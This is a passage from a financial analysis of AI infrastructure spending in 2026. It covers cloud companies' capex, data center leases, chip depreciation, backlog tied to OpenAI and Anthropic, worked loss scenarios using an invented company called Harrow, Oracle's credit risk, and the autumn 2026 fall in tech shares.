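None of these companies was trying to get out of many contracts during a slump in AI demand. A chip supplier with a waiting list may let one customer cancel because it can sell the same chips to the next. If many customers cancelled at once, it would have a much stronger reason to insist on payment. Past cancellations are therefore a poor guide to how much it would cost to get out of the $3.2 trillion in contracts if demand fell across the industry.

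### Long leases and short-lived chips

On Microsoft's summer earnings call, finance chief Amy Hood said that most of the company's capex goes on short-lived equipment such as processors, so it can slow its investment if demand weakens, according to *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese transcript and summary. Her argument is sound for chips Microsoft has yet to order, but it doesn't apply to a 15-year lease on the building meant to hold them.

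Companies spread the cost of equipment over the number of years they expect it to last, so that estimate affects their reported profit. Microsoft adopted a six-year estimate for its servers in 2022, and Alphabet did the same in 2023. In 2025 Meta lengthened its estimate from five years to five and a half. The same year Amazon, which buys similar equipment, shortened its estimate from six years to five for some of its servers and network equipment, citing the faster pace of development in AI. Alphabet said in its June filing that technological advances could change its estimate.

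The evidence from rental markets is mixed. Britzman, the Hargreaves Lansdown analyst, told City AM that cloud companies still saw rental demand for six-year-old Nvidia A100 chips. This suggests that a six-year life is realistic, at least while computing is scarce. But old chips can still be in demand and rent for far less than they did when new. In June 2025 Amazon cut its standard rental price for A100 servers by about a third, and for servers with the newer H100 chips by 44 percent. Current prices may be higher, because those cuts came before the shortage of 2026, when Hood said that demand still far exceeded supply.

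Data center owners may also remove old chips that still make money. Each building has a limited supply of power, and newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Once enough new chips are available, an owner may earn more by replacing the old ones than by running them until they fail. A chip's useful life therefore depends partly on how quickly newer chips improve and how easy they are to buy.

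Because the tenant generally buys the chips, a tenant with a long lease has to re-equip the building several times or pay rent on empty halls. Servers and network equipment make up about 60 percent of the cost of Alphabet's technical infrastructure in service, and land and buildings make up most of the rest. If Harrow's data center had the same split, a building worth $10.4 billion would hold about $15.6 billion of equipment. Harrow's $4 billion server order would cover only about a quarter of that equipment.

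Suppose Harrow fills the building when the lease begins at the end of 2028 and replaces everything every six years at the same price.

| End of year | Event | Equipment cost | Years left on the lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | First set of equipment | $15.6bn | 15 |
| 2034 | Second set | $15.6bn | 9 |
| 2040 | Third set | $15.6bn | 3 |
| 2043 | Lease ends | | 0 |

Harrow would spend about $47 billion on equipment over the life of the lease, roughly three times its $15 billion of rent. A count of its commitments at the end of 2026 would include the rent and the $4 billion server order. It would rightly leave out the other $43 billion, which Harrow has not promised to spend. But without the equipment, the building would earn nothing unless Harrow sublet it. The third set of equipment would have only three years to pay for itself before Harrow had to renew the lease or move it elsewhere.

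A shorter lease avoids much of this problem. Meta's first lease term in Louisiana is four years, less than the life it assumes for its servers, so it can decide whether to renew before it has to replace them. Buying cloud computing from another company, as Meta does under many contracts, avoids more of the problem because the supplier has to choose the chips and pay to replace them.

Whoever financed the building still needs a tenant after the first chips wear out. City AM reports that lenders have financed data centers on the assumption of 20 years of demand. If a building opens in 2028 with chips that last six years, someone will have to decide in about 2034 whether to buy replacements, and that decision will be the first test of the assumption.

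## Whether AI revenue can pay for the commitments

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent about $230 billion on capex in their latest quarter, an annual rate of $920 billion. Melissa Otto of the data service Visible Alpha expects technology infrastructure spending of $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027 (Gerut 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). The November report is right that this spending far outpaces AI revenue, but much of the spending is meant to earn money over many years, so the gap doesn't show whether the companies can pay for what they have ordered.

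### Cash flow and revenue in the latest quarter

The first four columns cover the quarter to September 2026, or to August 31 for Oracle. The last column gives yearly *run rates*, which scale up a recent month or quarter to a full year. The companies announced them in March and April 2026.

| | Capex | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow | Cloud revenue | AI revenue (yearly rate, spring 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
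| Alphabet | $51.4bn | $42.3bn | −$9.1bn | $30.7bn | No comparable figure |
| Amazon | $75.9bn | $168.3bn over 12 months | −$42.4bn over 12 months | $46.0bn | Over $15bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $32.8bn | −$2.1bn | None | No comparable figure |
| Microsoft | $39.4bn | About $55bn (estimate) | About $15bn (estimate) | $33.2bn | $37bn |
| Oracle | $28.5bn | $23.1bn | −$5.4bn | $7.4bn | No comparable figure |
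| OpenAI | | | | | About $24bn |
| Anthropic | | | | | Over $30bn |

Amazon (2026) reports its cash flow over 12 months, so those two figures shouldn't be compared with its quarterly capex. The Microsoft estimates assume that its operating cash flow grew 21 percent from $45.1 billion in the same quarter of 2025, the same rate as its operating profit. Microsoft's capex, including finance leases, was $45.2 billion, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion, but some computing capacity from outside suppliers arrived late.

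Microsoft is probably the only one of the five whose business still brings in clearly more cash than it spends on capex. Alphabet's position is a little better than its quarterly free cash flow suggests. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that changes in items such as inventory, unpaid customer bills and taxes reduced its cash flow by $21.2 billion compared with a year earlier. Without that swing, Alphabet's free cash flow would have been about $12 billion. But its capex has risen every quarter for more than a year, and it needs to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter of 2026 to meet its plan.

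Customer prepayments make Oracle's financial position look better than it is. They added $11.4 billion to its operating cash flow, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026), but Oracle still has to supply the computing they paid for. Without them, free cash flow would have been about −$16.8 billion in a quarter when revenue was $19.35 billion.

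### How much of the revenue comes from AI

Only the last column measures AI revenue alone. Cloud revenue also includes storage, databases, websites and other ordinary computing. Google Cloud's figure includes office software and sales of Google's own AI chips. Alphabet called the chip sales a meaningful contributor to the quarter's growth, but each sale brings in money only once, whereas renting out a chip can bring in money for years.

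Meta has no cloud business, and its AI mostly earns money through advertising. Its quarterly ad revenue rose 26 percent to $63.06 billion, but EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) notes that Meta did not say how much of the increase came from AI. If AI caused half of it, AI would be adding about $26 billion a year, compared with the $135 billion to $145 billion Meta plans to spend on capex in 2026.

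The AI revenues of Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic add up to about $106 billion a year, but this sum counts some money twice. If a bank pays Anthropic $100 to use an AI model, and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 of that for computing, the two companies together report $160 of revenue, although the bank spent only $100. Without double counting, the total is between about $54 billion, if all of Microsoft's and Amazon's AI revenue came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and about $106 billion, if none of it did.

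Capex of $920 billion a year is nearly nine times the higher revenue figure of $106 billion. The revenue figures are at least six months older than the capex figures, and AI revenue has grown very quickly. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled between the end of 2025 and April 2026. But even if the $106 billion had tripled by September, it would be only about a third of capex. Some capex has little to do with AI (Amazon's includes warehouse robots and satellites), but not enough to close the gap.

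### Many years of payments and one year of revenue

Comparing the $3.2 trillion with a year's AI revenue makes the problem look much worse than it is. Suppose Harrow, the invented computing company, owes $15 billion of rent over 15 years and has revenue of $3 billion a year. Its total commitment is five times its annual revenue, but each year's rent is only a third of that revenue. Harrow could be financially sound or in trouble, depending on its other costs.

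Alphabet's September filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). This total is almost nine times Google Cloud's revenue at its current yearly rate. But only $213 billion of Alphabet's purchase commitments fall due within a year, and the whole company, including advertising, brings in about $510 billion a year.

陈 points out that nearly $3 trillion of commitments at nine companies equals almost five times their capex over the past year. This comparison fairly describes the scale, but most of the orders are future capex, so the companies haven't taken on five extra years of spending.

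### A break-even example

A better test is how much revenue the committed equipment and buildings would have to earn each year to pay for themselves. This example assumes that the $1.9 trillion of orders in Bloomberg's count is for equipment that lasts six years, that the $1.3 trillion of leases is paid as equal yearly rent over 15 years, and that 60 percent of revenue is left after electricity, staff and other running costs.

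Yearly revenue = (orders ÷ equipment life + yearly rent) ÷ margin = ($1,900bn ÷ 6 + $87bn) ÷ 0.6 ≈ $670 billion

The companies would need this much once everything was in use, probably around the end of 2031. The 60 percent margin is a guess. Last quarter, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an operating margin of 39 percent and Google Cloud had one of 36 percent. Those figures are after rent and equipment depreciation, so the margins before those costs must be higher.

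| Assumptions | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|
| Six-year life, 60% margin, no return on the investment | $670bn |
| Equipment lasts four years | $940bn |
| Equipment lasts eight years | $540bn |
| Margin of 50% | $810bn |
| Margin of 70% | $580bn |
| Investors earn 8% a year on the equipment | $830bn |
| Four-year life, 50% margin and 8% return | $1,320bn |
| Eight-year life, 70% margin and no return | $460bn |

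The revenue needed depends most on how long the equipment lasts. If it lasts two years less, the companies need about $260 billion more, roughly twice the effect of losing ten percentage points of margin. The estimate is somewhat too high in one respect, because not all the orders are for equipment, and too low in another, because it leaves out everything the companies will need but haven't yet ordered.

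The $670 billion target looks reachable given current cloud revenue and growth. AWS, Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle's cloud infrastructure business together bring in about $470 billion a year at their latest quarterly rate, and their combined revenue grew by nearly 60 percent over the past year. Much of today's equipment will also have worn out by 2031, so some of the revenue it earns will move to the new machines.

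If AI revenue alone had to pay for the commitments, it would need to reach six to 12 times its spring level of $54 billion to $106 billion. To get there by the end of 2031, it would have to grow roughly 40 to 55 percent a year. AI revenue has been growing faster than that, but few businesses this large have kept up such growth for more than five years.

AI companies also have to earn more from their own customers than they pay for computing. If they bought all of this capacity and spent half their revenue on it, their customers would have to pay them about $1.3 trillion a year. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, uses a similar rule of thumb. According to 陈, it expects $1.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending worldwide in 2026 and puts the break-even point at $3 trillion. Sequoia's original 2023 calculation was for revenue over the whole life of the equipment. If the $3 trillion is read the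 same way and the equipment lasts six years, equipment bought in 2026 would have to bring in $500 billion a year.

### The companies' reply

The companies' main answer is that customers have already signed contracts for much of the computing. The $1.45 trillion of backlog at the end of March was roughly $627 billion at Microsoft, $460 billion at Google Cloud and $364 billion at Amazon. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results put its commercial backlog at $677 billion at the end of September, and Amazon's had reached $578 billion by then, according to Wallstreetcn. Even if Google Cloud's backlog had not grown since March, the three would together have more than $1.7 trillion. Oracle's $664 billion brings the total to about $2.4 trillion.

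The four companies other than Meta have a backlog of about $2.4 trillion, almost the same as their share of the $3.2 trillion. But backlog is revenue, and the companies have to pay running costs out of it. At a 60 percent margin, it would leave a little over $1.4 trillion for equipment and rent. The remaining $1 trillion or so would have to come from contracts the companies have not yet signed. Part of the backlog also has to pay for equipment that is already running, and Microsoft's commercial backlog includes ordinary software subscriptions.

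The second part of the reply is that cloud revenue is growing quickly. AWS revenue rose 39 percent, its fastest growth in nearly five years. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) notes that Microsoft had never before disclosed Azure's quarterly revenue, which rose 48 percent to $33.2 billion. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 percent, and its operating profit more than tripled to $11.1 billion, according to *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026). Oracle's infrastructure revenue rose 121 percent to $7.4 billion, according to *甲骨文(ORCL.US)AI豪赌迎来回报！* (智通财经, 2026).

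Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach $1 trillion of yearly revenue within five to ten years. Reaching $1 trillion from today's $184 billion would take growth of about 40 percent a year for five years or 18 percent a year for ten. The slower growth is much easier to believe, but the companies will have paid for most of their orders well before the ten years are over.

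The companies also point to a shortage of capacity. Jassy said that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which works out at more than two million a year, and that "customers are gobbling it up", D'Innocenzio reported. Hood said in October that demand at Microsoft still exceeded supply. This is good evidence that today's equipment will not sit idle, but weaker evidence about 2030, because the orders are meant to end the shortage and prices may fall once it ends.

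### How much depends on OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft's backlog grew 73 percent in a year, but most of the increase came in a single quarter. It rose from $392 billion in September 2025 to $625 billion in December, after OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. It grew only 8 percent over the next nine months. Microsoft said in January that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of the $625 billion.

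The other cloud companies also depend heavily on OpenAI or Anthropic. This table shows their backlog, the largest contracts that the companies have announced or the press has reported, and how much each cloud company has invested or pledged to invest in OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Supplier | Backlog | Contracts with OpenAI | Contracts with Anthropic | Invested or pledged in the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
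| Microsoft | $677bn | About $280bn | $30bn | Up to $18bn |
| Oracle | $664bn | About $300bn | None known | None known |
| Amazon | $578bn | $138bn | Over $100bn | Up to $83bn |
| Alphabet | About $460bn in March | Amount unknown | About $200bn | Up to $43bn |
| Total | About $2.4tn | About $720bn | About $330bn | Up to $144bn |

The value of Oracle's contract with OpenAI comes from a Wall Street Journal report of September 2025, and the value of Alphabet's with Anthropic from a report by The Information in May 2026. On these figures, the two customers account for about $1.05 trillion, or 44 percent, of the four suppliers' backlog. The share is approximate because they have already used some of the computing, which lowers it, and have also signed newer contracts, which raise it. Amazon, for example, lists OpenAI among the customers that made new AWS agreements in the three months to October.

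OpenAI and Anthropic both need much more revenue or much more money from investors to pay for their commitments, but OpenAI's shortfall is considerably larger. OpenAI's contract with Oracle reportedly averages $60 billion a year for about five years, and its Amazon contracts average about $17 billion a year. Together these come to more than three times its annualized revenue in March 2026, not counting what it will pay Microsoft. Anthropic's contracts with Alphabet and Amazon average about $50 billion a year, while its annualized revenue in April was over $30 billion.

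Oracle has taken some precautions. It signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in its latest quarter, and many of the customers will pay in advance or supply their own chips, according to 金融界's *6640亿天量订单，现金流却倒亏54亿* (2026). Customers that supply chips bear the loss if the chips become obsolete. But these contracts make up less than 5 percent of Oracle's backlog, and Oracle must still pay rent on its buildings.

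Oracle expects about half its backlog to become revenue within three years, Wallstreetcn reports. That would average about $110 billion a year, while Oracle forecasts total revenue of $90 billion or more for its current financial year. Oracle will be much larger by 2029 if its customers pay as planned, and the forecast depends more on OpenAI than on any other customer.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

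Suppose Harrow invests $1 billion in a young AI company, which then signs a contract to buy $3 billion of computing from Harrow. Harrow reports $3 billion of backlog, but a third of the money to pay for it will come from Harrow's own investment. The computing may still be useful, and the AI company may find plenty of customers. But the contract is weaker evidence of demand than a $3 billion order from a customer spending its own money.

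Suppliers are funding AI companies that buy from them. Amazon has pledged up to $50 billion to OpenAI and holds a large stake in Anthropic, and both companies buy computing power from Amazon. Nvidia has promised the two AI companies up to $40 billion. The suppliers' investments and pledges total about $184 billion, some of which depends on conditions the AI companies have not yet met.

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic spent all $184 billion on their cloud contracts, the money would cover about 18 percent of the $1.05 trillion. Circular financing therefore explains a modest part of the backlog. It could have a larger effect by helping the AI companies attract outside investors, who may see a big supplier's investment as a sign of strong demand. 陈 argues that the companies lock in spending through long contracts and use their share prices to support financing, and that this loop encourages overinvestment.

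The loop could grow. 陈 reports that in August, Nvidia set up a platform with six institutions, including BlackRock, Blackstone and Goldman Sachs, to finance computing. The platform is meant to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors, which would help Nvidia's customers buy chips they could not otherwise afford.

Suppliers also buy from each other. Amazon's list of new AWS customers includes Meta, Nvidia and Oracle. When Meta agrees to buy computing from Amazon, the agreement adds to both Meta's commitments and Amazon's backlog. Meta has to earn that money from its advertisers and users, so treating Amazon's backlog and Meta's future ad revenue as separate sources of payment would count the same money twice.

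These investments can also make profits harder to interpret. A year ago Amazon's quarterly profit included a $9.5 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the latest quarter, after a gain of more than $10 billion a year earlier. Operating profit excludes such gains and losses, so it is a better guide to whether the cloud business can pay for its equipment.

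### What depreciation will do to profits

Companies with negative free cash flow can still report healthy operating profit, mainly because of *depreciation*, which spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. When Harrow pays $4 billion for servers, its cash falls by the full amount at once. If the servers last six years, its profit falls by only $0.67 billion a year. Depreciation starts when the servers are ready for use, so equipment still waiting for a building does not yet reduce profit.

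Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capex in the latest quarter but recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation, Rijo reports. Depreciation rose 49 percent over the year, while capex rose 114 percent. If 60 percent of new capex goes on equipment that lasts six years and the rest on buildings that last 25, each quarter of capex at the current level would add about $1.5 billion to quarterly depreciation. After four such quarters, quarterly depreciation would be about $6 billion higher, an increase equal to about 15 percent of Alphabet's current quarterly operating profit. If the equipment lasted only four years, the increase would equal about 21 percent.

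These estimates leave out savings as older equipment reaches the end of its life, but they may also underestimate how much of the equipment is short-lived. About three-quarters of Microsoft's latest capital spending went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to 第一财经.

The same method can be applied to the full $3.2 trillion. Spreading the orders over six years and adding the rent gives a cost of about $400 billion a year. The five companies' combined operating profit is running at roughly $580 billion a year, excluding Meta's $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement. If their revenue did not grow, the new costs could reduce that profit by about 70 percent, though savings as old equipment wore out would offset some of the loss. No growth is a very pessimistic assumption, but the calculation shows why a slowdown would hurt profits long before it threatened the companies' ability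 to pay.

Profits have not suffered much yet. AWS's operating margin rose from about 35 percent to 39 percent over the past year despite heavy spending. At Oracle, where AI computing makes up a larger part of the business, gross margin has fallen noticeably. However, 金融界 reports that tight control of other costs kept Oracle's adjusted operating margin at 42 percent.

### When a given AI capability gets 13 times cheaper

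The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. An AI company that charged $13 for a task one year might therefore have to charge $1 the next. Its revenue from that kind of task would fall by 38 percent if customers bought eight times as many of these tasks, and rise by 54 percent if they bought 20 times as many.

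So far demand seems to have grown enough to make up for falling AI prices. Amazon says the amount of text processed by Bedrock, its service for running AI models, grew nearly 17-fold in a year, while Fortune 500 companies' spending on it grew nearly sevenfold. The two figures cover different groups of customers, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much prices fell.

Many customers also move to newer models that can do harder work, and pay more for them than last year's models now cost. Microsoft told investors that prices for high-quality models had been better than it expected.

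The rent on a chip doesn't have to fall when the price of a task does. Better software lets the same chip do more tasks in an hour, so its owner can charge the same hourly rate if there is enough work to keep the chip busy. Oracle said that when contracts for its AI chips expired in its latest quarter, new or renewing customers took the chips at prices 20 percent higher than before, even though most of the chips were at least four years old. This gives some support to the assumption that chips have a six-year life, though Oracle was renewing those contracts during a shortage.

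The risk is greater for the long commitments. If a 13-fold yearly fall continued for two years, the work that fills a data center today would cost less than 1 percent of what it does now. To maintain its revenue, a company with 15 years of rent to pay would need customers to buy more than a hundred times as much of that work, or to keep moving to harder tasks.

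## Who would bear the losses if demand fell short

If customers bought much less AI computing than the cloud companies expect, AI companies would lose money first, and the losses could reach pension funds. How far they spread would depend on how much each company or lender in between could absorb, and on who had promised to cover whose losses.

### One leased data center in a slump

Suppose Harrow, the invented computing company, moves into its leased data center at the end of 2028. It owes $1 billion a year in rent until 2043 and has installed $15.6 billion of equipment that lasts six years. A single AI company pays $6 billion a year for all the computing. After $2.4 billion in running costs and $1 billion in rent, Harrow has $2.6 billion a year left, just enough to pay for the equipment over its life.

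The landlord spent $10 billion on the building, using $2 billion of its own money and $8 billion borrowed at 7 percent. It repays the loan in 15 equal yearly payments:

Yearly payment = $8 billion × 0.07 / (1 − 1.07⁻¹⁵) ≈ $0.88 billion

| Who owes | What it owes each year | Cushion | Promise that could shift the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | $6bn to Harrow | Its cash, and whatever its investors will add | A supplier's guarantee, like Broadcom's in the Big Sky deal |
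| Harrow | $1bn to the landlord | Profits from other business, subletting | Another company's rent guarantee, like those Alphabet gives |
| Landlord | $0.88bn to its lenders | $0.12bn of spare rent, and its own $2bn | The tenant's residual value guarantee |
| Lenders | Returns to their own investors | Their capital | Insurance against default |

At the end of 2030, the AI company runs out of money and stops paying. Harrow offers the computing to other customers, but its competitors also have spare capacity, so Harrow gets only half the old price. After running costs, it has $0.6 billion a year to cover $1 billion of rent. That leaves nothing to recover the $10.4 billion it has not yet earned back on the equipment. When the equipment wears out in 2034, Harrow has nine years left on the lease and little reason to buy more.

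If Harrow has a large profitable business elsewhere, it keeps paying the rent. Its shareholders bear the whole loss, and the landlord and lenders lose nothing.

If Harrow goes bankrupt instead, its non-cancelable lease gives the landlord much less protection. US bankruptcy law lets a company abandon a lease and limits the landlord's claim for future rent to the greater of one year or 15 percent of the remaining term, up to three years. With 13 years left, the claim falls from $13 billion to about $1.95 billion, and the landlord shares whatever is available with Harrow's other unsecured creditors.

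The landlord then finds a tenant who will pay $0.6 billion a year, which doesn't cover the loan. The lenders, who are owed $7.3 billion, take the building and sell it for $6 billion. They lose $1.3 billion, or 18 cents on the dollar, and the landlord loses its $2 billion. The lenders might later recover part of their loss from the claim against Harrow.

One of the lenders could be a private credit fund, which lends investors' money directly to companies. Suppose the fund holds $1 billion of the loan and raised $600 million of that from pension funds and $400 million from a bank. An 18 percent loss costs the fund $180 million. The pension funds bear all of it, which is 30 percent of the money they put in.

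A residual value guarantee would protect the lenders if Harrow were still solvent. Suppose Harrow had taken a shorter lease, guaranteed that the building would be worth $7.3 billion, and left. It would pay the $1.3 billion shortfall, and the lenders would lose nothing. Meta's guarantee in Louisiana likewise protects bondholders at the expense of Meta's shareholders. A guarantee from a company that had gone bankrupt in the slump would be worth little.

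A delayed Oracle project in New Mexico has already raised the question of whether a tenant can avoid paying rent. Oracle cited a delay in the power supply when it gave the developer, a Blue Owl company, a *force majeure* notice, which is a claim that events outside a company's control excuse or postpone its duties. Banks had lent $18 billion for the project. People familiar with the loan said Oracle would have to pay rent even if the power never arrived, according to Wallstreetcn, which relayed a report by The Information. One banker thought the notice might still lead some banks to demand stricter terms.

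### Which companies could absorb the loss

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could probably keep paying their landlords through a slump. In July 2026, S&P rated Microsoft AAA, its top grade, Alphabet AA+ and Amazon AA (Quirke, 2026, *Oracle Is One Step From Junk*). Meta was rated AA− in late 2025. All four ratings are well above BBB−, the lowest grade that isn't junk. Ma reports that Moody's saw no imminent risk to the large cloud companies' investment-grade ratings.

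S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB− on July 9. It said it had underestimated how much Oracle would need to invest, and it now expected a free cash flow deficit of about $42 billion in the financial year to May 2027, nearly double its earlier forecast. S&P also called Oracle's dependence on OpenAI a key credit risk.

Oracle's leases are also the heaviest relative to its cash flow. These are the latest figures for three of the companies, with cash flow scaled up from one quarter to a year:

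| | Uncommenced leases | Cash from operations, yearly rate | Leases as a multiple of cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $329bn | About $220bn | 1.5 |
| Meta | $356bn | About $131bn | 2.7 |
| Oracle, without customer prepayments | $288bn | About $47bn | 6.1 |

Oracle also has $125.3 billion of debt, according to 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026).

S&P gave the new rating a stable outlook, which means it did not expect to change it soon. In *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, accounting professor Kevin Koharki (2026) disputes that decision, noting that S&P acknowledged Oracle's financial ratios were not investment-grade at the time. S&P kept Oracle at investment grade because it expected the company to be "harvesting cash flow at years three, four, five of their contracts". Koharki also points out that S&P's forecast has Oracle's debt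 growing by 412 percent from 2022 to 2028 but its interest costs by only 271 percent, which would require much lower interest rates. The gap may have another explanation, because companies can add interest on construction to the cost of the asset, and S&P's measure of debt may include leases.

Koharki argues more persuasively that Oracle has little room for setbacks. S&P might lower the rating if Oracle's debt rises relative to its earnings or if free cash flow is not positive in 2028. 中财网 reports that Oracle's management expects positive free cash flow only from the second half of its 2028 financial year. S&P also assumes in its outlook that Oracle could sell new shares to strengthen its finances. Oracle's share price had fallen 47 percent in 2026 by the start of December, so raising the same sum would take nearly twice as many shares as in January.

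A downgrade of Oracle to junk would affect investors who have never lent to a data center. Oracle has about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of US investment-grade corporate bonds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). Many funds follow such an index or can hold only investment-grade bonds, so they would have to sell Oracle's.

Specialist operators such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing, have no large software or advertising business to fall back on. Their lenders depend mainly on a few customers continuing to pay. In October, investors demanded more than 10 percentage points of extra yield to hold CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, according to 杨 in *黑石AirTrunk推迟15亿美元REIT IPO*.

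Chip suppliers would lose sales quickly, because customers free to reduce their orders would do so first. Nvidia has little debt for its size, but it and Broadcom would still have to pay their own suppliers, and might have to pay out on their chip guarantees at the same time.

### How lenders have responded

Lenders are still financing AI. By the middle of 2026, S&P had counted $225 billion of bonds from large cloud companies and related ones such as Nvidia, more than ten times the total a year earlier. It thought the full-year total might reach $400 billion. The Bank of England expects the large cloud companies alone to issue more than $305 billion in 2026, or about 8 percent of all investment-grade corporate bonds, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Riskier borrowers had sold about $55 billion of AI-related junk bonds by autumn.

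These sales have barely raised borrowing costs for the strongest companies. The extra yield on large cloud companies' bonds rose by about 0.25 percentage points during the year, compared with 0.04 points for investment-grade companies in general. The companies that build data centers for them have had more trouble borrowing.

| Date | Borrower and purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | QTS, a data center operator that Blackstone owns | Seven-year notes at 1.6 points above Treasuries |
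| April 2026 | QTS, for a data center with ties to Microsoft | 1.375 points above Treasuries |
| August 2026 | QTS, for a Microsoft-linked data center in Georgia | $3.9bn at a yield of 7.228% |
| Autumn 2026 | CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner developing a data center for Meta | $2.3bn with 7.875% interest, sold at 98.5 cents on the dollar |
| November 2026 | QTS, general private borrowing | Sale cut from $800m to about $300m |

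New Project Media's *QTS nets USD 1.7bn private placement with four banks* gives the terms of the first deal, and Treasury & Risk (2026) gives those of the second. The rates are not fully comparable because Treasury yields also rose by August, which accounts for part of the increase. But even if five-year Treasuries yielded 5 percent at the time, investors were demanding 2.2 percentage points more than that. At that rate, they placed orders for about six times the amount on offer, according to 鲍 in *科技基建融资代价高昂，黑石QTS以垃圾债利率发行投资级债券，认购达六倍*.

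The November sale ran into problems because some investors thought the yield was too low and others already held as much QTS debt as their limits allowed. A lender can therefore reach its limit on data center debt even if it has no doubts about the tenants. 金融界 reports that Blackstone was unwilling to offer a much higher yield because investors would then have used it as a benchmark for Blackstone's other debt.

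Morgan Stanley found that all four junk-rated data center bonds since July had sold below face value, compared with three of the previous ten. By October, Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG had become more cautious about data center loans, although no major debt deal had collapsed.

Several share sales did fail. AirTrunk, another Blackstone data center business, postponed a $1.5 billion listing in Singapore after considering raising the yield from 5.5 percent to about 6 percent, at a time when ten-year US Treasuries were paying 5.22 percent. The Australian operator Firmus withdrew its listing after cutting the price by up to a quarter. 杨 attributes AirTrunk's failure to interest rates and Firmus's to an unrealistic valuation, so neither shows that investors had given up on AI.

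Lenders that once relied on a strong tenant now seem to worry more about the landlord and the construction. CleanSpark's tenant, Meta, is a very safe company to lend to, yet CleanSpark had to sell its bonds at a discount and promise to repay part of the debt early. A developer may be unable to collect Meta's rent if it hasn't finished the building. Developers can still borrow on good terms against completed buildings. In July, KBRA (2026) gave a preliminary A+ rating to $3.6 billion of debt backed by 12 finished QTS data centers, all leased to investment-grade cloud companies.

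### The cost of insuring Oracle's debt

A *credit default swap* pays the buyer if a company defaults, in return for a yearly fee. In July 2026, the fee for five years of protection on Oracle's debt reached a record 1.98 percent of the amount insured (赵, *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*). At the end of November, the fees for both Oracle and SpaceX were at record highs (Duprey, 2026, *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default*). On December 4, Oracle's fee reached 3.85 percent, or about $385,000 a year to insure $10 million of debt (BriefTea, *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, citing Reuters).

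The fee gives a rough estimate of the chance of default. If lenders would lose 60 percent of their money in a default, a common assumption, the calculation is:

Yearly chance of default ≈ yearly fee ÷ share of money lost = 3.85% ÷ 0.6 ≈ 6.4%

Over five years, that adds up to about 28 percent, compared with 15 percent at the July price. The true chance of default is probably lower because the sellers want extra payment for taking the risk, and many buyers are investors hedging other AI holdings. But historically only a few percent of companies rated BBB− have defaulted within five years, so either investors are overestimating Oracle's risk or S&P's rating is too high.

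Oracle's bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47 percent on December 4. Oracle would have to offer close to that rate on new unsecured bonds, though it doesn't pay that rate on money it has already borrowed. Each $10 billion borrowed at 8.47 percent would cost $847 million a year in interest.

### The fall in AI shares

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite reached a record on October 6 and then fell for several reasons. On October 13, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, warned that financing might replace parts shortages as the industry's main bottleneck. A JPMorgan analyst called the warning the most direct cause of that day's fall in technology shares.

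Alphabet's shares fell 13 percent on October 29, their worst day on record, after growth in search advertising slowed. Amazon then reported much lower free cash flow and less revenue than analysts expected. Intel fell 29 percent on October 30 after forecasting a long slowdown in personal computer sales, according to Lang and Uberti (2026), in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's woes wipe out $1 trillion of semiconductor market cap* attributed chip companies' $1 trillion loss in market value that day to Intel and the weak market for personal computers. Falling chip shares therefore did not always mean falling demand for AI, since the AI boom had hurt Intel's sales by making memory chips more expensive for computer makers.

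The sharpest fall came after the US midterm elections. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported on November 5 that the companies in the Nasdaq 100 were set to lose more than $2 trillion in value. Investors worried about returns on AI spending, and feared that the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction and leave smaller firms, already hurt by higher interest rates, unable to raise money. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) also linked the fall to voters' rejection of data centers. UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30 percent of the US capacity due to open in 2028.

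A construction pause would affect the companies in the chain differently than a fall in demand would. Cloud companies with data centers already in use might benefit from the resulting shortage. Developers with half-built sites would suffer, and so would chip suppliers whose customers had nowhere to install new equipment. On November 5, Nvidia shares fell 9 percent and CoreWeave 12 percent, while Alphabet fell only 2 percent and Amazon 2.5 percent. The data center operators Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN each lost more than 14 percent.

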